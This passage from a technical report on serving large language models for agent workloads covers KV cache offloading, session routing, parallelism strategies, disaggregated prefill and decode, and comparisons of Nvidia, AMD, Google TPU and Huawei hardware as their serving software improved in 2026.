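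Other agent workloads have much shorter contexts. In the Artificial Analysis test, agents fix problems in public code repositories over up to 200 turns, and the mean input is only about 27,000 tokens. A server could hold several times as many of these sessions in the same memory, so the number of agents a chip can serve is hard to interpret without their context lengths.

### Moving cached context to server memory and disk

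When HBM fills up, the serving program has to evict some cached blocks. If it deletes them, the chips must prefill those tokens again if the session continues. It can instead keep a copy in the server's ordinary memory, which is called KV offloading. Disks hold more data than this memory but take longer to read.

Loading a long context from server memory is often much faster than recomputing it. In a test with ATOM, loading 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took roughly 2.5 seconds. When vLLM's developers added offloading for DeepSeek V4, output throughput was 81.7% higher than with recomputation and the mean request took 46.6% less time.

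The serving program usually copies each block to server memory as soon as it enters the HBM cache. If the server memory and the HBM cache are the same size, they hold mostly the same blocks, and the server memory adds little. Quilici and colleagues therefore recommend 1.5 to 3 times as much server memory as HBM cache. Offloading blocks to server memory also requires efficient transfers. On AMD chips, vLLM long lacked a function for combining many small copies into larger ones, and none of AMD's best AgentX results for the MiniMax M3 model used offloading.

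vLLM can also pool the memory and disks of several servers, so that a session can find its cache wherever it runs next. AgentX doesn't test disk storage yet. It also shortens every pause to at most five minutes, although one in ten of the pauses by users that Zhu and colleagues recorded lasted more than 20 minutes. Its results therefore give little information about how well an operator could keep cached context over a lunch break, for example.

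### How more memory becomes more throughput

The weights take up a fixed amount of HBM, and the KV cache gets most of what remains:

sessions that fit ≈ (total HBM − weights − working space) ÷ (cache bytes per token × tokens per session)

The B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200, but eight B300s serving DeepSeek V4 Pro have a little over twice as much room for the cache as eight B200s. At 4.25 bits per weight, the model takes up about 0.85 TB. That leaves 0.65 TB of the roughly 1.5 TB on the B200s and 1.45 TB of the roughly 2.3 TB on the B300s, before setting aside working space.

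Quilici and colleagues measured a similar ratio in AgentX runs with vLLM, with 3 TB of server memory in both cases:

| | Eight B300s | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent sessions | 384 | 196 |
| Tokens that fit in the HBM cache | about 43 million | about 22 million |
| Hit rate from HBM | 91% | 73% |
| Additional hit rate from server memory | 1.36% | nearly 20% |

The total hit rate is 92% to 93% on both systems, so they recompute about the same share of their input, but the B200s have to fetch nearly a fifth of it from server memory. Doubling the cache doesn't double throughput, because a larger batch slows each step. Running 384 sessions instead of 196 would almost double output only if each session still received tokens at the same speed.

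The B200s had about half the cache but also about half the sessions, so both systems had room for around 112,000 tokens per session. The average space per session therefore can't explain the B200s' lower HBM hit rate. One possible reason is that each chip in this configuration has a separate cache. A single million-token session would fill over a third of a B200's cache but less than a fifth of a B300's, so a few very long sessions could cause many more evictions on the B200. The test can't confirm this because it varied both the chip and the number of sessions.

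Server memory can't fully replace HBM, because chips need a sequence's cache in HBM to decode it efficiently. The older H200, which has less HBM than the B200, offers competitive performance for its price on DeepSeek V4 when there are few sessions. At higher loads, it depends so much on server memory that Quilici and colleagues call its latency unreasonable.

### Routing sessions to their cached context

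When chips have separate caches, a router has to send each request to the chip that already holds its context. Quilici and colleagues found that this failed badly with MiniMax M3 on four GB200 chips, each with a quarter of the cache. With 32 concurrent sessions, the hit rate was 28.8%, although 96.0% was theoretically possible. When a 300,000-token session returned to the wrong chip, that chip had to recompute everything. At the lower hit rate, a chip would have to prefill about 101,000 tokens of a 142,000-token request instead of 5,700. With 40 sessions, the system had 0.6 times the throughput of one that divided every request among all four chips, and its 90th-percentile wait for a first token was more than three times as long.

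"Sticky" routing avoids this by sending every request in a session to the same chip. This can leave some chips much busier than others, so vLLM's developers tried sending requests to chips with shorter queues or more free memory. Every such policy did worse on AgentX than sticky routing. Even when the new chip could fetch the session's cache from a shared pool, the incoming blocks took up HBM that other sessions needed.

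That result depends on users pausing only briefly between requests. If a user returns after the chip has evicted the session's cache, there is less benefit in sending the request back to that chip. Nvidia's Dynamo router compromises between the two approaches. According to Nvidia, it considers both how much of a request each group of chips has cached and how busy the group is.

Subagents cause problems even when routing works well. A subagent that starts with a fresh context has little or nothing in the cache, so its first request needs a full prefill. SemiAnalysis explains that when many of these requests arrive together, the slowest waits for a first token get longer, even if replies stream quickly once they begin. The new contexts also take up memory, and SemiAnalysis' *Optimizations for Agentic Workloads* warns that they can push out the main agent's cache, which the main agent needs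 again as soon as the subagents finish.

At worst, a full cache stops a server. LMCache, a program that manages offloaded cache, used to reserve HBM for a request's whole context before loading any of it. In a test with 32 concurrent sessions of more than 100,000 tokens, the waiting requests together reserved all the memory, so none could proceed, and the server stopped after 28 requests. A later version reserves memory one chunk at a time and completed all 120 requests in the same test.

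vLLM's developers plan to separate the first request of a session, which usually needs a long prefill, from later ones that can reuse the cache. The router could then send the two kinds of request to different groups of chips, each with settings suited to its work.

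## Spreading one model over many chips

The operator has to decide how large each group of chips should be before a router can choose between groups. Each group must hold at least one full copy of the model, and the largest open models no longer fit on one server. Kimi K3 is slightly too large for a server with eight B200 chips, so it needs a second server regardless of how many users it has.

Dividing a model also makes it faster, because every chip adds memory bandwidth. A single B200 would take 46.5 milliseconds to read GLM-5's 372 GB of 4-bit weights, if they fit in its memory. Eight chips that each read an eighth of the weights take 5.8 milliseconds. The actual speed-up depends on how the operator divides the model and how much data the chips must exchange as a result.

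### Ways to divide a model

Tensor parallelism cuts each table of weights into slices and gives every chip one slice. The chips all work on the same token at once, but each computes only part of the result, so they have to add up the parts and share the total. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens in every layer. If a model represents each token as 7,000 two-byte numbers, a message carries 14 kilobytes per token, which a fast link can move in a fraction of a microsecond. However, starting an exchange takes about 7 microseconds in Erdil's model. With two exchanges in each of 80 layers, these delays add 1.1 milliseconds to every step. Communication therefore takes up most of each step when an operator spreads a small batch over many chips, or when the links between the chips are slow.

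Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. A chip sends data to the next one only after finishing its own layers, so even slow links rarely delay it. But each token passes through the chips one after another, and only the chip holding a layer reads that layer's weights. Pipelining therefore adds memory and total throughput but does not speed up output for a single user. It also needs enough sequences to keep every chip busy, and inputs of different lengths leave some chips idle at times. Quilici and colleagues report that until recently the inference software vLLM could not combine pipelining with speculative decoding, which made Kimi K3 very slow on B200 servers.

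Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DistServe*, used queueing theory to compare these two methods for prefill. Suppose *R* requests arrive per second at random times, and one chip would need *D* seconds for each. With two chips, the average time to first token is:

pipeline parallelism: D + R × D² ÷ (4 × (2 − R × D))

tensor parallelism: D ÷ K + R × D² ÷ (2 × K × (K − R × D))

Suppose one chip takes 1 second to process a request, and splitting the request across two chips with tensor parallelism makes processing 1.6 times as fast. Communication between the chips keeps this speed-up below 2. With one request every five seconds, the average wait, including processing, is 0.67 seconds with tensor parallelism and 1.03 with pipelining. With 1.5 requests per second, the averages are 5.3 and 1.75 seconds. Tensor parallelism processes each request faster, but it loses capacity to communication,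 so long queues form earlier as traffic grows.

Data parallelism copies the model and divides the requests among the copies. Independent copies don't have to communicate, but each one stores and reads all the weights. With large MoE models, operators often copy only the attention layers. Each chip then computes attention for its own users and stores their KV caches, while all the chips share the expert computation. A chip processing a very long context can delay the others at the next expert layer.

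Context parallelism divides one long sequence among chips. In prefill, each chip processes part of the input. In decode, each chip reads part of the KV cache, and the chips combine their results with the same kind of rescaling that FlashAttention uses between blocks. On AMD's ATOM, dividing prefill this way cut the mean time to first token by 35% to 43%. Total throughput rose by up to about 49% with 64,000 input tokens, according to Quilici and colleagues. The gain grows with input length because a short input leaves little work to divide among the chips.

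### One token's path through an expert layer

Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. In wide expert parallelism, the experts are spread over more chips than the eight in a typical server. Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts in each expert layer, so a group of 32 chips would hold 28 per chip. One token passes through such a layer in four steps:

1. **Routing.** The chip that did the token's attention scores the experts and picks 16 of them.
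2. **Dispatch.** It sends the token's numbers to every chip that holds one of those experts. If the choice were random, the 16 experts would be on about 13 different chips.
3. **Expert computation.** Each of those chips multiplies the numbers by its experts' weights, together with tokens that arrived from other chips.
4. **Recombination.** The chips send their results back, and the first chip adds them up using the router's scores as weights. The token then moves on to the next layer.

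Engineers call the exchanges in steps 2 and 4 all-to-all because every chip may send data to every other. These exchanges take longer than an all-reduce, but spreading the model over more chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to read. Over eight chips, Kimi K3's 1,488 GB of 4-bit weights take up 186 GB per chip, and reading them all at 8 TB per second takes 23 milliseconds. Over 32 chips, they take up 46.5 GB per chip and the read takes 5.8 milliseconds. On a GB300 with 288 GB of HBM, using 32 chips also leaves about 240 GB per chip for the KV cache and working space, compared with about 100 GB when using eight.

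These savings depend on spreading the work evenly, since the layer isn't finished until the slowest chip is. Suppose eight tokens each pick 16 experts at random across the 32 chips. The average chip receives four picks, but the busiest will probably receive eight or nine. Nearly every pick is for a different expert, so the busiest chip reads about twice as many weights as the average one. With 800 tokens, the average chip receives 400 picks and the busiest only about 10% more, and every chip reads all its experts' weights regardless.

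Real routers don't pick experts at random. They may pick some experts more often for code, for example, and the chips holding those experts then stay overloaded even in large batches. Operators can put copies of popular experts on several chips, but this uses more memory and only works while the same experts stay popular.

### Fast links within a rack, slower ones between racks

Wide expert parallelism needs fast links between chips. In the 32-chip example, suppose each chip handles 64 sequences and represents each token as 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each when sent to the experts and two bytes each when returned. Each token then causes about 270 kilobytes of traffic per layer. Over 90 layers, every chip sends about 1.6 GB per step.

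Within a GB200 rack, a chip can send 900 GB per second over NVLink, Nvidia's fast network, so sending this traffic takes about 1.7 milliseconds. Between racks, chips use InfiniBand or Ethernet. An 800-gigabit-per-second connection carries 100 GB per second, so the same traffic takes 16 milliseconds, almost three times as long as reading the weights. Kimi K3 should need less traffic because its experts work on a compressed version of each token, but NVLink would still be nine times as fast.

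A fast domain is a set of chips joined by the faster kind of link. The table gives the manufacturers' approximate ratings for five such domains. Link speeds count both directions together, so 1.8 TB per second means 0.9 TB per second each way.

| System | Chips in fast domain | HBM per chip | HBM bandwidth per chip | Link speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | about 190 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
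| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod | 9,216 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 0.8 TB/s |

Comparing domains by chip count alone can be misleading, because their chips are connected differently. In Nvidia's racks, switches connect every chip to every other. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) connect directly to only a few neighbours, so a message across a large pod passes through many chips. An operator would normally serve one copy of a model on a small part of the pod. However, each exchange starts faster on a TPU. Ibarra and colleagues put the delay on Blackwell's NVLink at several times that of the links on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Rubin reduces the delay by needing fewer back-and-forth messages for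 each transfer.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Together, the 384 chips have about twice the memory bandwidth of a GB300 rack, but the operator has to split the model into smaller pieces to use it. Nvidia also combines racks into larger systems, and describes a Vera Rubin installation that connects 16 NVL72 racks (1,152 GPUs) through separate racks of network switches.

The value of a large fast domain depends on how quickly each user receives tokens. On DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues found that each chip in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server when each user received 60 tokens per second. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage per chip and cost more per token. At that speed, batches are so small that eight chips can handle the work, and the links to the rack's other 64 chips add little.

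### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode benefit from different ways of dividing the model, but chips that do both must use the same one for both. The two phases also delay each other, even with chunked prefill. Disaggregated serving runs the two phases on separate groups of chips. The prefill group processes the input and produces the first token. The KV cache then moves to the decode group, which generates the remaining tokens.

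Zhong and colleagues give an example with a 13-billion-parameter model, 512 input tokens and 64 output tokens. One A100 chip doing both prefill and decode could handle about 1.6 requests per second within their latency limits for the first token and later ones. A chip doing only prefill could handle 5.6, and one doing only decode could handle 10. Two prefill chips and one decode chip can therefore handle 10 requests per second together, or 3.3 per chip, about twice the rate of a chip doing both.

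To keep both groups busy, the operator needs this ratio:

prefill chips ÷ decode chips = requests per second per decode chip ÷ requests per second per prefill chip

In the example, the best ratio of prefill chips to decode chips is 10 ÷ 5.6, or about 1.8. If replies became four times as long, a decode chip would handle about 2.5 requests per second and the best ratio would fall to about 0.45. *DistServe* therefore monitors the traffic and recalculates the split when it changes. On AgentX, one of the GB300 configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro uses three prefill groups of eight chips and one decode group of 16, a ratio of 1.5.

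Moving the cache takes bandwidth. SemiAnalysis calculates the minimum for a given input length as:

bandwidth needed = KV cache size ÷ prefill time

If prefill for 142,000 tokens of Kimi K3 took 10 seconds, transferring the roughly 4.3 GB of cache in that time would require only 0.43 GB per second. Older models needed much more bandwidth. The cache of OPT-66B, one of the models in the 2024 tests, took up 1.13 GB for 512 tokens. That is about 80 times as much per token as the part of Kimi K3's cache that grows with the number of tokens. At 10 requests per second, OPT-66B would need 90 gigabits per second, but the connection between the test servers provided only 25. *DistServe* kept the matching layers for prefill and decode on the same server, so the cache could move over NVLink. Transfers then made up less than 0.1% of total request time, even for a model with 175 billion parameters.

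In those tests, *DistServe* handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems, or met limits up to 12.6 times as strict. These are the best cases from different comparisons. Against a system with chunked prefill, it handled only 1.6 times as many requests for code completion and 1.8 times as many for summarising. The models are now obsolete and the competing programs have improved, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Zhong and colleagues expected less benefit for operators with only a few chips, or for offline work in which nobody is waiting for a reply.

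More recent results depend heavily on the software. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that disaggregation raised total throughput per chip at almost every interactivity level on DeepSeek R1 with Nvidia's software. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only with large batches and slow replies, probably because of poorly optimised kernels. In August, Quilici and colleagues saw much the same on AgentX. With eight MI355X chips for each phase, disaggregation raised throughput slightly at slow settings but lowered it at fast ones, and it sharply increased the wait for the first token at many settings.

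For disaggregated systems, InferenceX calculates output per chip by dividing output tokens by the number of decode chips alone. In the GB300 configuration with 24 prefill chips and 16 decode chips, this gives a figure 2.5 times as high as dividing by all 40 chips that an operator has to pay for.

The transfer can also be slow or faulty. If the two groups divide the attention heads differently, the cache for one request breaks into thousands of small pieces, each transferred separately. On MiniMax M3 with five concurrent sessions, this pushed the 99th-percentile transfer delay to 26.7 seconds. Combining the pieces first cut it to 0.125 seconds. In SGLang, a related fault put cached blocks in the wrong positions. In a test with a shared input of 127,500 tokens, the model found only 2 of 128 hidden facts before the repair and all 128 afterwards.

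### Where rack-scale systems lose

Quilici and colleagues report that ordinary eight-chip B200 and B300 servers produced more tokens per dollar than GB200 and GB300 racks when running MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters, on AgentX. The best results came from B300 servers that used tensor parallelism across only two chips.

This is partly because MiniMax M3 doesn't need dozens of chips for memory. At 4.25 bits per weight, it would take up about 230 GB, and two B300s together have 576 GB. None of the best decode configurations used expert parallelism either, probably because there were too few simultaneous requests to keep all the experts evenly busy.

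The racks also lacked good kernels for spreading this model widely, whether by experts, tensor slices or context. No system in the test used context parallelism, although it would seem to suit a workload in which one request in ten has more than about 317,000 input tokens. MiniMax M3 has only four sets of keys and values per layer. When eight chips share them, each set is on two chips, so the current method can divide that set's cache at most two ways. If the operator can't use the whole rack for one copy of the model, they pay for fast links that bring little benefit.

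The router was another bottleneck. Nvidia's Dynamo has to track every cached context, so its work grows with the number and length of active sessions. In AgentX tests with 512 sessions, processing the cache records in batches raised median output throughput by 22.2% on the same chips. Dividing attention by user also worked badly, because sessions often returned to a chip that didn't hold their cache, as in the four-chip GB200 test described earlier.

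Better kernels and routing could narrow the gap, and Quilici and colleagues expect Nvidia to improve the rack results. The comparison relies on SemiAnalysis' own benchmark and cost model and has not been independently checked. A rack also did worse on Kimi K3, where MI355X chips running ATOM delivered more performance per dollar than a GB300 rack running vLLM when whole requests took 40 to 60 seconds. Kimi K3 is far too large for two chips, so a rack can deliver less performance per dollar even when the model is big enough to need one.

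### Chips that keep weights in on-chip memory

For the most time-sensitive work, some manufacturers keep weights in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the chip itself instead of in HBM. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so a chip can hold little of it. The table shows how long each chip needs to read its entire memory once, which is also the minimum time per pass for a dense model whose weights fill that memory.

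| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 190 GB of HBM | 8 TB/s | 24 milliseconds |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB of HBM | 22 TB/s | 13 milliseconds |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 150 TB/s | 3 microseconds |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 2 microseconds |

The Groq figures come from daily.dev's summary of an Nvidia article. The figures for Cerebras, whose processor takes up a whole silicon wafer, come from SemiAnalysis. Communication and other delays make real systems far slower than these minimum times. Even so, SemiAnalysis reports that Cerebras serves a dense 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server could, regardless of the server's software.

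That speed comes with limited memory capacity. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack has 256 language processing units (LPUs) with 128 GB of SRAM in total. Kimi K3's weights, stored at 4.25 bits each, would fill about 12 of these racks, or 34 Cerebras systems, without counting the KV cache. A single GB300 rack has about 20 TB of HBM, enough for the weights and the cached contexts of thousands of sessions.

Nvidia combines GPUs and LPUs. Rubin GPUs run prefill and store the KV cache. During decode, the GPUs compute attention and the LPUs compute the expert layers. Each token therefore passes back and forth between GPUs and LPUs in every layer, which makes the delay between them critical.

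LPX went into full production in August 2026, and Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* names Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as its first customers. NVIDIA cites a test by Artificial Analysis in which LPX generated 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. But at 8 bits per weight, this model's 31 billion parameters would fill only about a quarter of one LPX rack, so the result is weak evidence of how LPX would perform on models with trillions of parameters. The speed of one reply also doesn't show how many users the system can serve at once. Jon Peddie Research sees the larger test as utilisation, the range of supported models and the economics of deployment.

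Chipmakers can also build specialised chips for prefill. Nvidia's Rubin CPX design, announced in 2025, replaces HBM with 128 GB of memory that costs less than half as much per gigabyte. SemiAnalysis put its bandwidth at 2 TB per second, about a tenth of what Nvidia then planned for the main Rubin chip. Prefill can work with this lower bandwidth because it reuses each weight for many tokens, but the chip would be a poor choice for decode.

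An operator who buys specialised chips has to predict demand when placing the order. It may buy too many and leave some idle, or buy too few. With 20 fast racks and demand for 30, it has to turn away a third of its highest-paying traffic. SemiAnalysis estimates that changing the mix of chips would take months of moving and rewiring equipment, whereas software can reassign GPUs within hours. Xiaomi and Z.ai chose the flexibility of GPUs and run TileRT on them for their fast services. However, GPUs can't match the top speed of SRAM chips on models small enough to fit on those chips.

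## How much software changes the output of the same chip

An operator that keeps the same GPUs for several years will run many versions of the serving software on them. Repeating tests on the same hardware shows how much each new version improves performance. Almost all public tests of this kind come from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark. Patel and colleagues describe the benchmark as widely reproduced and validated, but that is SemiAnalysis' own account.

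### DeepSeek V4 Pro from release day to day 43

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, vLLM and SGLang could run it on Nvidia's chips the same day. Shan and colleagues report that most of the published settings for the B200 and B300 worked without major problems. A GB200 rack with separate prefill and decode groups reached up to five times the B200's performance at low interactivity. On day 3, SGLang added multi-token prediction, which substantially raised throughput at higher speeds.

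AMD's MI355X could barely run the model. The 4-bit experts in the released weights did not work on it, so the first tests used a version with 8-bit weights throughout. ATOM, AMD's serving program, had cache space for only one request at a time.

| Chip and software | At or near release | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| B200, vLLM | worked on release day | about 1.7 times the output by 5 June, at 50 tokens per second per user |
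| B300, SGLang | worked on release day | three times the output within a week |
| MI355X, SGLang | 1 to 2 tokens per second for each user | over 100 times the throughput by day 26 |
| MI355X, ATOM | one request at a time | up to 512 requests at a time |

The MI355X's largest percentage gain came from the first change after the 25 April version. A few days later, AMD's engineers got the 4-bit experts working, moved attention from generic PyTorch code to proper kernels and turned on AMD's equivalent of CUDA graphs. The next change was a fast kernel for an operation that the model performs in every layer. With it, the MI355X overtook Nvidia's older H200 for the first time, though only at low interactivity. On 19 May, the engineers replaced the remaining fallback code and fused several small operations. SemiAnalysis also began testing up to 1,024 simultaneous requests, which added a high-throughput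 end to the curve.

The headline "100x performance improvement in 26 Days" therefore compares two very different set-ups. The later one has better kernels, but also 4-bit experts and much larger batches. The earlier one was unusable, giving each user only one or two tokens per second. An operator who promised 50 tokens per second could not have used the MI355X at all on release day, so there is no baseline for calculating a speedup at that rate. The headline shows how long AMD took to get the model working properly, not how much faster a working system can become.

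The software on Nvidia's chips already worked before the changes. The B300's threefold gain came from MegaMoE, a fused kernel for expert layers that DeepSeek released with the model, and from spreading the experts over four chips instead of eight. MegaMoE processes the experts in waves, so the chips can exchange tokens for some experts while computing others. DeepSeek calculates that this overlap could run the expert layers of the smaller V4 Flash model up to 1.92 times as fast as a simple kernel does, which would mean that the simple kernel spends nearly half its time on communication.

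GB300 racks also improved, but it is unclear why. Shan and colleagues link the most dramatic gains to a version of MegaMoE with 4-bit activations, introduced on 2 June, but they also attribute the main improvements entirely to a new division of the chips, with no change to kernels or precision. By 20 May, each decode group had 16 chips instead of 8 and received work from four to twelve prefill groups instead of one or two. On day 43, the GB300 with multi-token prediction was ahead of every other system at every speed tested.

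### GB200 racks between 2025 and July 2026

DeepSeek R1 provides a longer record on a system that already worked well. The cloud company CoreWeave tested the model on a GB200 rack in 2025, and SemiAnalysis tested it on the same type of rack in July 2026. Ibarra and colleagues compare both results with one set of results for Nvidia's newer Rubin rack. Dividing the two comparisons cancels out Rubin:

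GB200's gain = Rubin's cost advantage over GB200 in 2025 ÷ Rubin's cost advantage over GB200 in July 2026

| Tokens per second per user | Advantage over GB200 in 2025 | Advantage over GB200 in July 2026 | GB200's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | a little over 2 times | about 1.5 times | about 1.4 times |
| 150 | nearly 8 times | between 1.5 and 3 times | 2.7 to 5.3 times |
| 200 | about 5 times | about 3 times | about 1.7 times |

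The range at 150 tokens per second is wide because the article's text gives Rubin's advantage over the July 2026 system only for speeds up to 100 tokens per second and from 200 upwards. Even the low end is well above the gains at the other speeds, probably because the 2025 software had to shrink its batches sharply to reach 150 tokens per second, while the newer software could still run large ones.

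CoreWeave says its 2025 system already used 4-bit weights, speculative decoding, separate prefill and decode groups, and wide expert parallelism. If so, the gains came from better versions of these methods. However, two different organisations ran the tests, so differences in set-up may explain some of the change, and SemiAnalysis has not verified CoreWeave's figures. All the results are for 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so they leave out the caching and routing improvements that matter most for agents.

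### Nvidia and AMD on coding agents

AgentX does include caching and routing. On this benchmark, the ranking of Nvidia and AMD changes with the model, the serving program and the required speed. The table gives results from August 2026. All rows except those for Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M3 compare performance per dollar, using SemiAnalysis' estimates of ownership cost.

| Model | AMD system | Nvidia system | Result |
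|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | MI355X, ATOM | GB300 rack, vLLM | AMD ahead when whole requests take 40 to 60 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MI355X, SGLang | B200, vLLM | Level for whole requests until 21 August, then Nvidia ahead |
| GLM 5.3 | MI355X, ATOM | GB300 rack, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM | AMD ahead on part of the range |
| GLM 5.3 | MI355X, SGLang | Nvidia chips, SGLang | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens per second per user |
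| Qwen3.5 | AMD chips, SGLang | Nvidia chips, SGLang | Nvidia over 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user |
| MiniMax M3 | AMD chips | Nvidia chips | Nvidia far ahead, especially with long contexts |

The change on DeepSeek V4 Pro came from software that Nvidia and Inferact, a company founded by vLLM's developers, added to vLLM. But the MI355X had matched only one of Nvidia's options. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the B200 with SGLang and the B300 with vLLM were already ahead of it before 21 August.

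AMD's wins on Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 both depend on ATOM. Quilici and colleagues report that most AI companies don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features they need. The only production user they know of is a small advertising unit at Alibaba. An operator committed to vLLM or SGLang would not get these results from the same chips. SemiAnalysis has urged AMD to move its improvements from ATOM into vLLM and SGLang.

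SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* argues that at 150 tokens per second, where the gap is fivefold, tokens from AMD's chips would cost more than tokens from Nvidia's even if AMD's chips were free. This is plausible at that speed. If a token costs five times as much on AMD's chips, and power, buildings and other running costs make up more than a fifth of that cost, the running costs alone exceed the full cost of a token on Nvidia's chips.

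The claim that Nvidia would stay cheaper even if AMD's hardware were free fails at lower speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5.3* compares Nvidia's B300 with AMD's MI355X at 50 tokens per second per user. Counting input and output tokens, the B300 produces 34,534 tokens per second at $0.018 per million, and the MI355X produces 18,266 at $0.023. With free AMD hardware, Nvidia would stay cheaper only if hardware made up less than about 22% of AMD's costs, which would be an unusually small share for AI chips.

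AMD's software has also improved since August. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on MI355X* covers runs up to 7 October 2026 and includes TileRT as well as ATOM and SGLang. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5.2* lists only 10,382 tokens per second for the MI355X at the same speed, serving program and precision. GLM 5.3 is GLM 5.2 with additional training, so most of the 1.76-fold difference is probably due to software.

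### Missing functions and features that do not work together

vLLM long lacked a function for batching memory copies on AMD chips. Version 7.14 of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA platform, added it. Because the function had been missing, AMD's best MiniMax M3 results did not use server memory, while all of Nvidia's best results above 20 concurrent sessions did. Mooncake, a program that moves cached context between servers, long had no way to send data over the network directly into AMD chips' memory, so the data had to pass through ordinary server memory first.

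Other features exist but do not work on AMD's chips. vLLM lists context parallelism as unsupported on every AMD option. It also has separate program files for running MiniMax M3 on Nvidia and AMD chips. At first, only the Nvidia file contained the code that speculative decoding needs, so the server stopped during start-up on AMD chips. AMD's older MI300X uses a different 8-bit number format from newer chips, and vLLM read the cached keys and values in the wrong format, so the model used altered numbers.

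Some kernels run correctly but leave most of the chip idle. When one type of attention kernel decoded a single sequence on an MI355X, a fixed setting in the code divided the work into only 16 parts, although the chip has 256 compute units. A fix was still awaiting approval in August.

Nvidia's chips have had similar problems. The MI355X was far ahead of the B200 on Kimi K3 until vLLM could combine pipeline parallelism with speculative decoding. SGLang compiled a new attention kernel for almost every context length it encountered, which hardly matters in a test with fixed lengths. Compiling one kernel for all lengths raised output on AgentX by 26.75% with 384 concurrent sessions.

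AMD has published the improvements it plans for DeepSeek V4 on vLLM, and SemiAnalysis expects them to raise performance. AMD's engineers have also fixed many faults that AgentX exposed. One change to ATOM splits long prefills into chunks and passes them through groups of chips that each hold some of the model's layers. This change doubled output on GLM 5.2 under heavy load and cut the median time to first token from 28.6 to 8.7 seconds.

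Faster results on short inputs may not carry over to agents. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* reports that the peak output of AMD's MI355X on Qwen3.5 rose from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second between February and May 2026, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The gain came from three new kernels and from splitting the model across two or four chips instead of eight. Yet in August, when the test used agent sessions, Nvidia was more than 20 times better than AMD on the same model. AMD also did badly on MiniMax M3, which Quilici and colleagues blame on AMD's managers for rewarding work on short, single requests.

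### Google's TPUs

Google has run its own models on TPUs for years, but outside developers have had much weaker software for the chips. vLLM's current TPU version translates many models from PyTorch into JAX, Google's programming framework. A replacement called TorchTPU lets PyTorch use TPUs directly.

In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested the new software on Google's Ironwood chip in September. They ran Qwen3.5 with 8-bit weights, 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Neither side of the comparison used speculative decoding or separate groups for prefill and decode.

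| Tokens per second per user | Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Input and output tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| 100 | Cost per million input and output tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood produced about 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Most of this difference comes from SemiAnalysis' estimate that a B200 costs about 43% more per hour to own, since Ironwood produced only 5% more tokens per second. Ironwood's mean time to first token was longer, at 5.4 seconds compared with 3.75 for the B200.

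The test conditions favoured Ironwood, which has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips keep their lead when they use 4-bit weights, although these can reduce accuracy. A GB300 rack with separate prefill and decode groups was about 30% better per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times. Google runs prefill and decode separately for its own Gemini models but has not finished adapting that software for outside users. The public could not yet repeat the test in September because TorchTPU was still in private beta, with an open release planned for mid-October.

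Most individual improvements to the TPU software were modest. One change stored the fixed-size tables of Qwen3.5's linear attention only for active requests, which freed about 76 gigabytes of memory and raised output by 18% in one test. Another rearranged the KV cache to avoid padding. It doubled the usable cache space in one configuration and raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 simultaneous requests. The engineers measured these gains with different settings and sometimes different models, so multiplying them would not give the total improvement.

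### DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips

When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, only Nvidia's software could run them on the first day. Shan and colleagues report that V4 also ran on Huawei's Ascend chips from the first day, and that DeepSeek served part of its own paid service on them. Huawei published benchmark figures and a guide to optimising the model at the same time.

A recorded trace of V4 Flash on the Ascend 950DT, a chip for decode and training, shows that Huawei had optimized how the model runs. In a system that divides the experts among 16 processors, the chips run the experts that every token uses at the same time as the ones the router picked. Fused kernels combine arithmetic with communication. A small general-purpose processor on each chip calculates how to divide the attention work, which avoids a slow exchange with the server's main processor.

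None of this shows how fast the Ascend chips are compared with Nvidia's. In June, SemiAnalysis planned to test them against the H200 and B200 with the same benchmark, but gave no comparable speeds. Huawei reports the time per decode step instead of the time per token, so its figures also need converting. If a step takes 20 milliseconds and speculative decoding yields 2.5 tokens per step, a user receives 125 tokens per second. At 1.5 tokens per step, the user receives 75.

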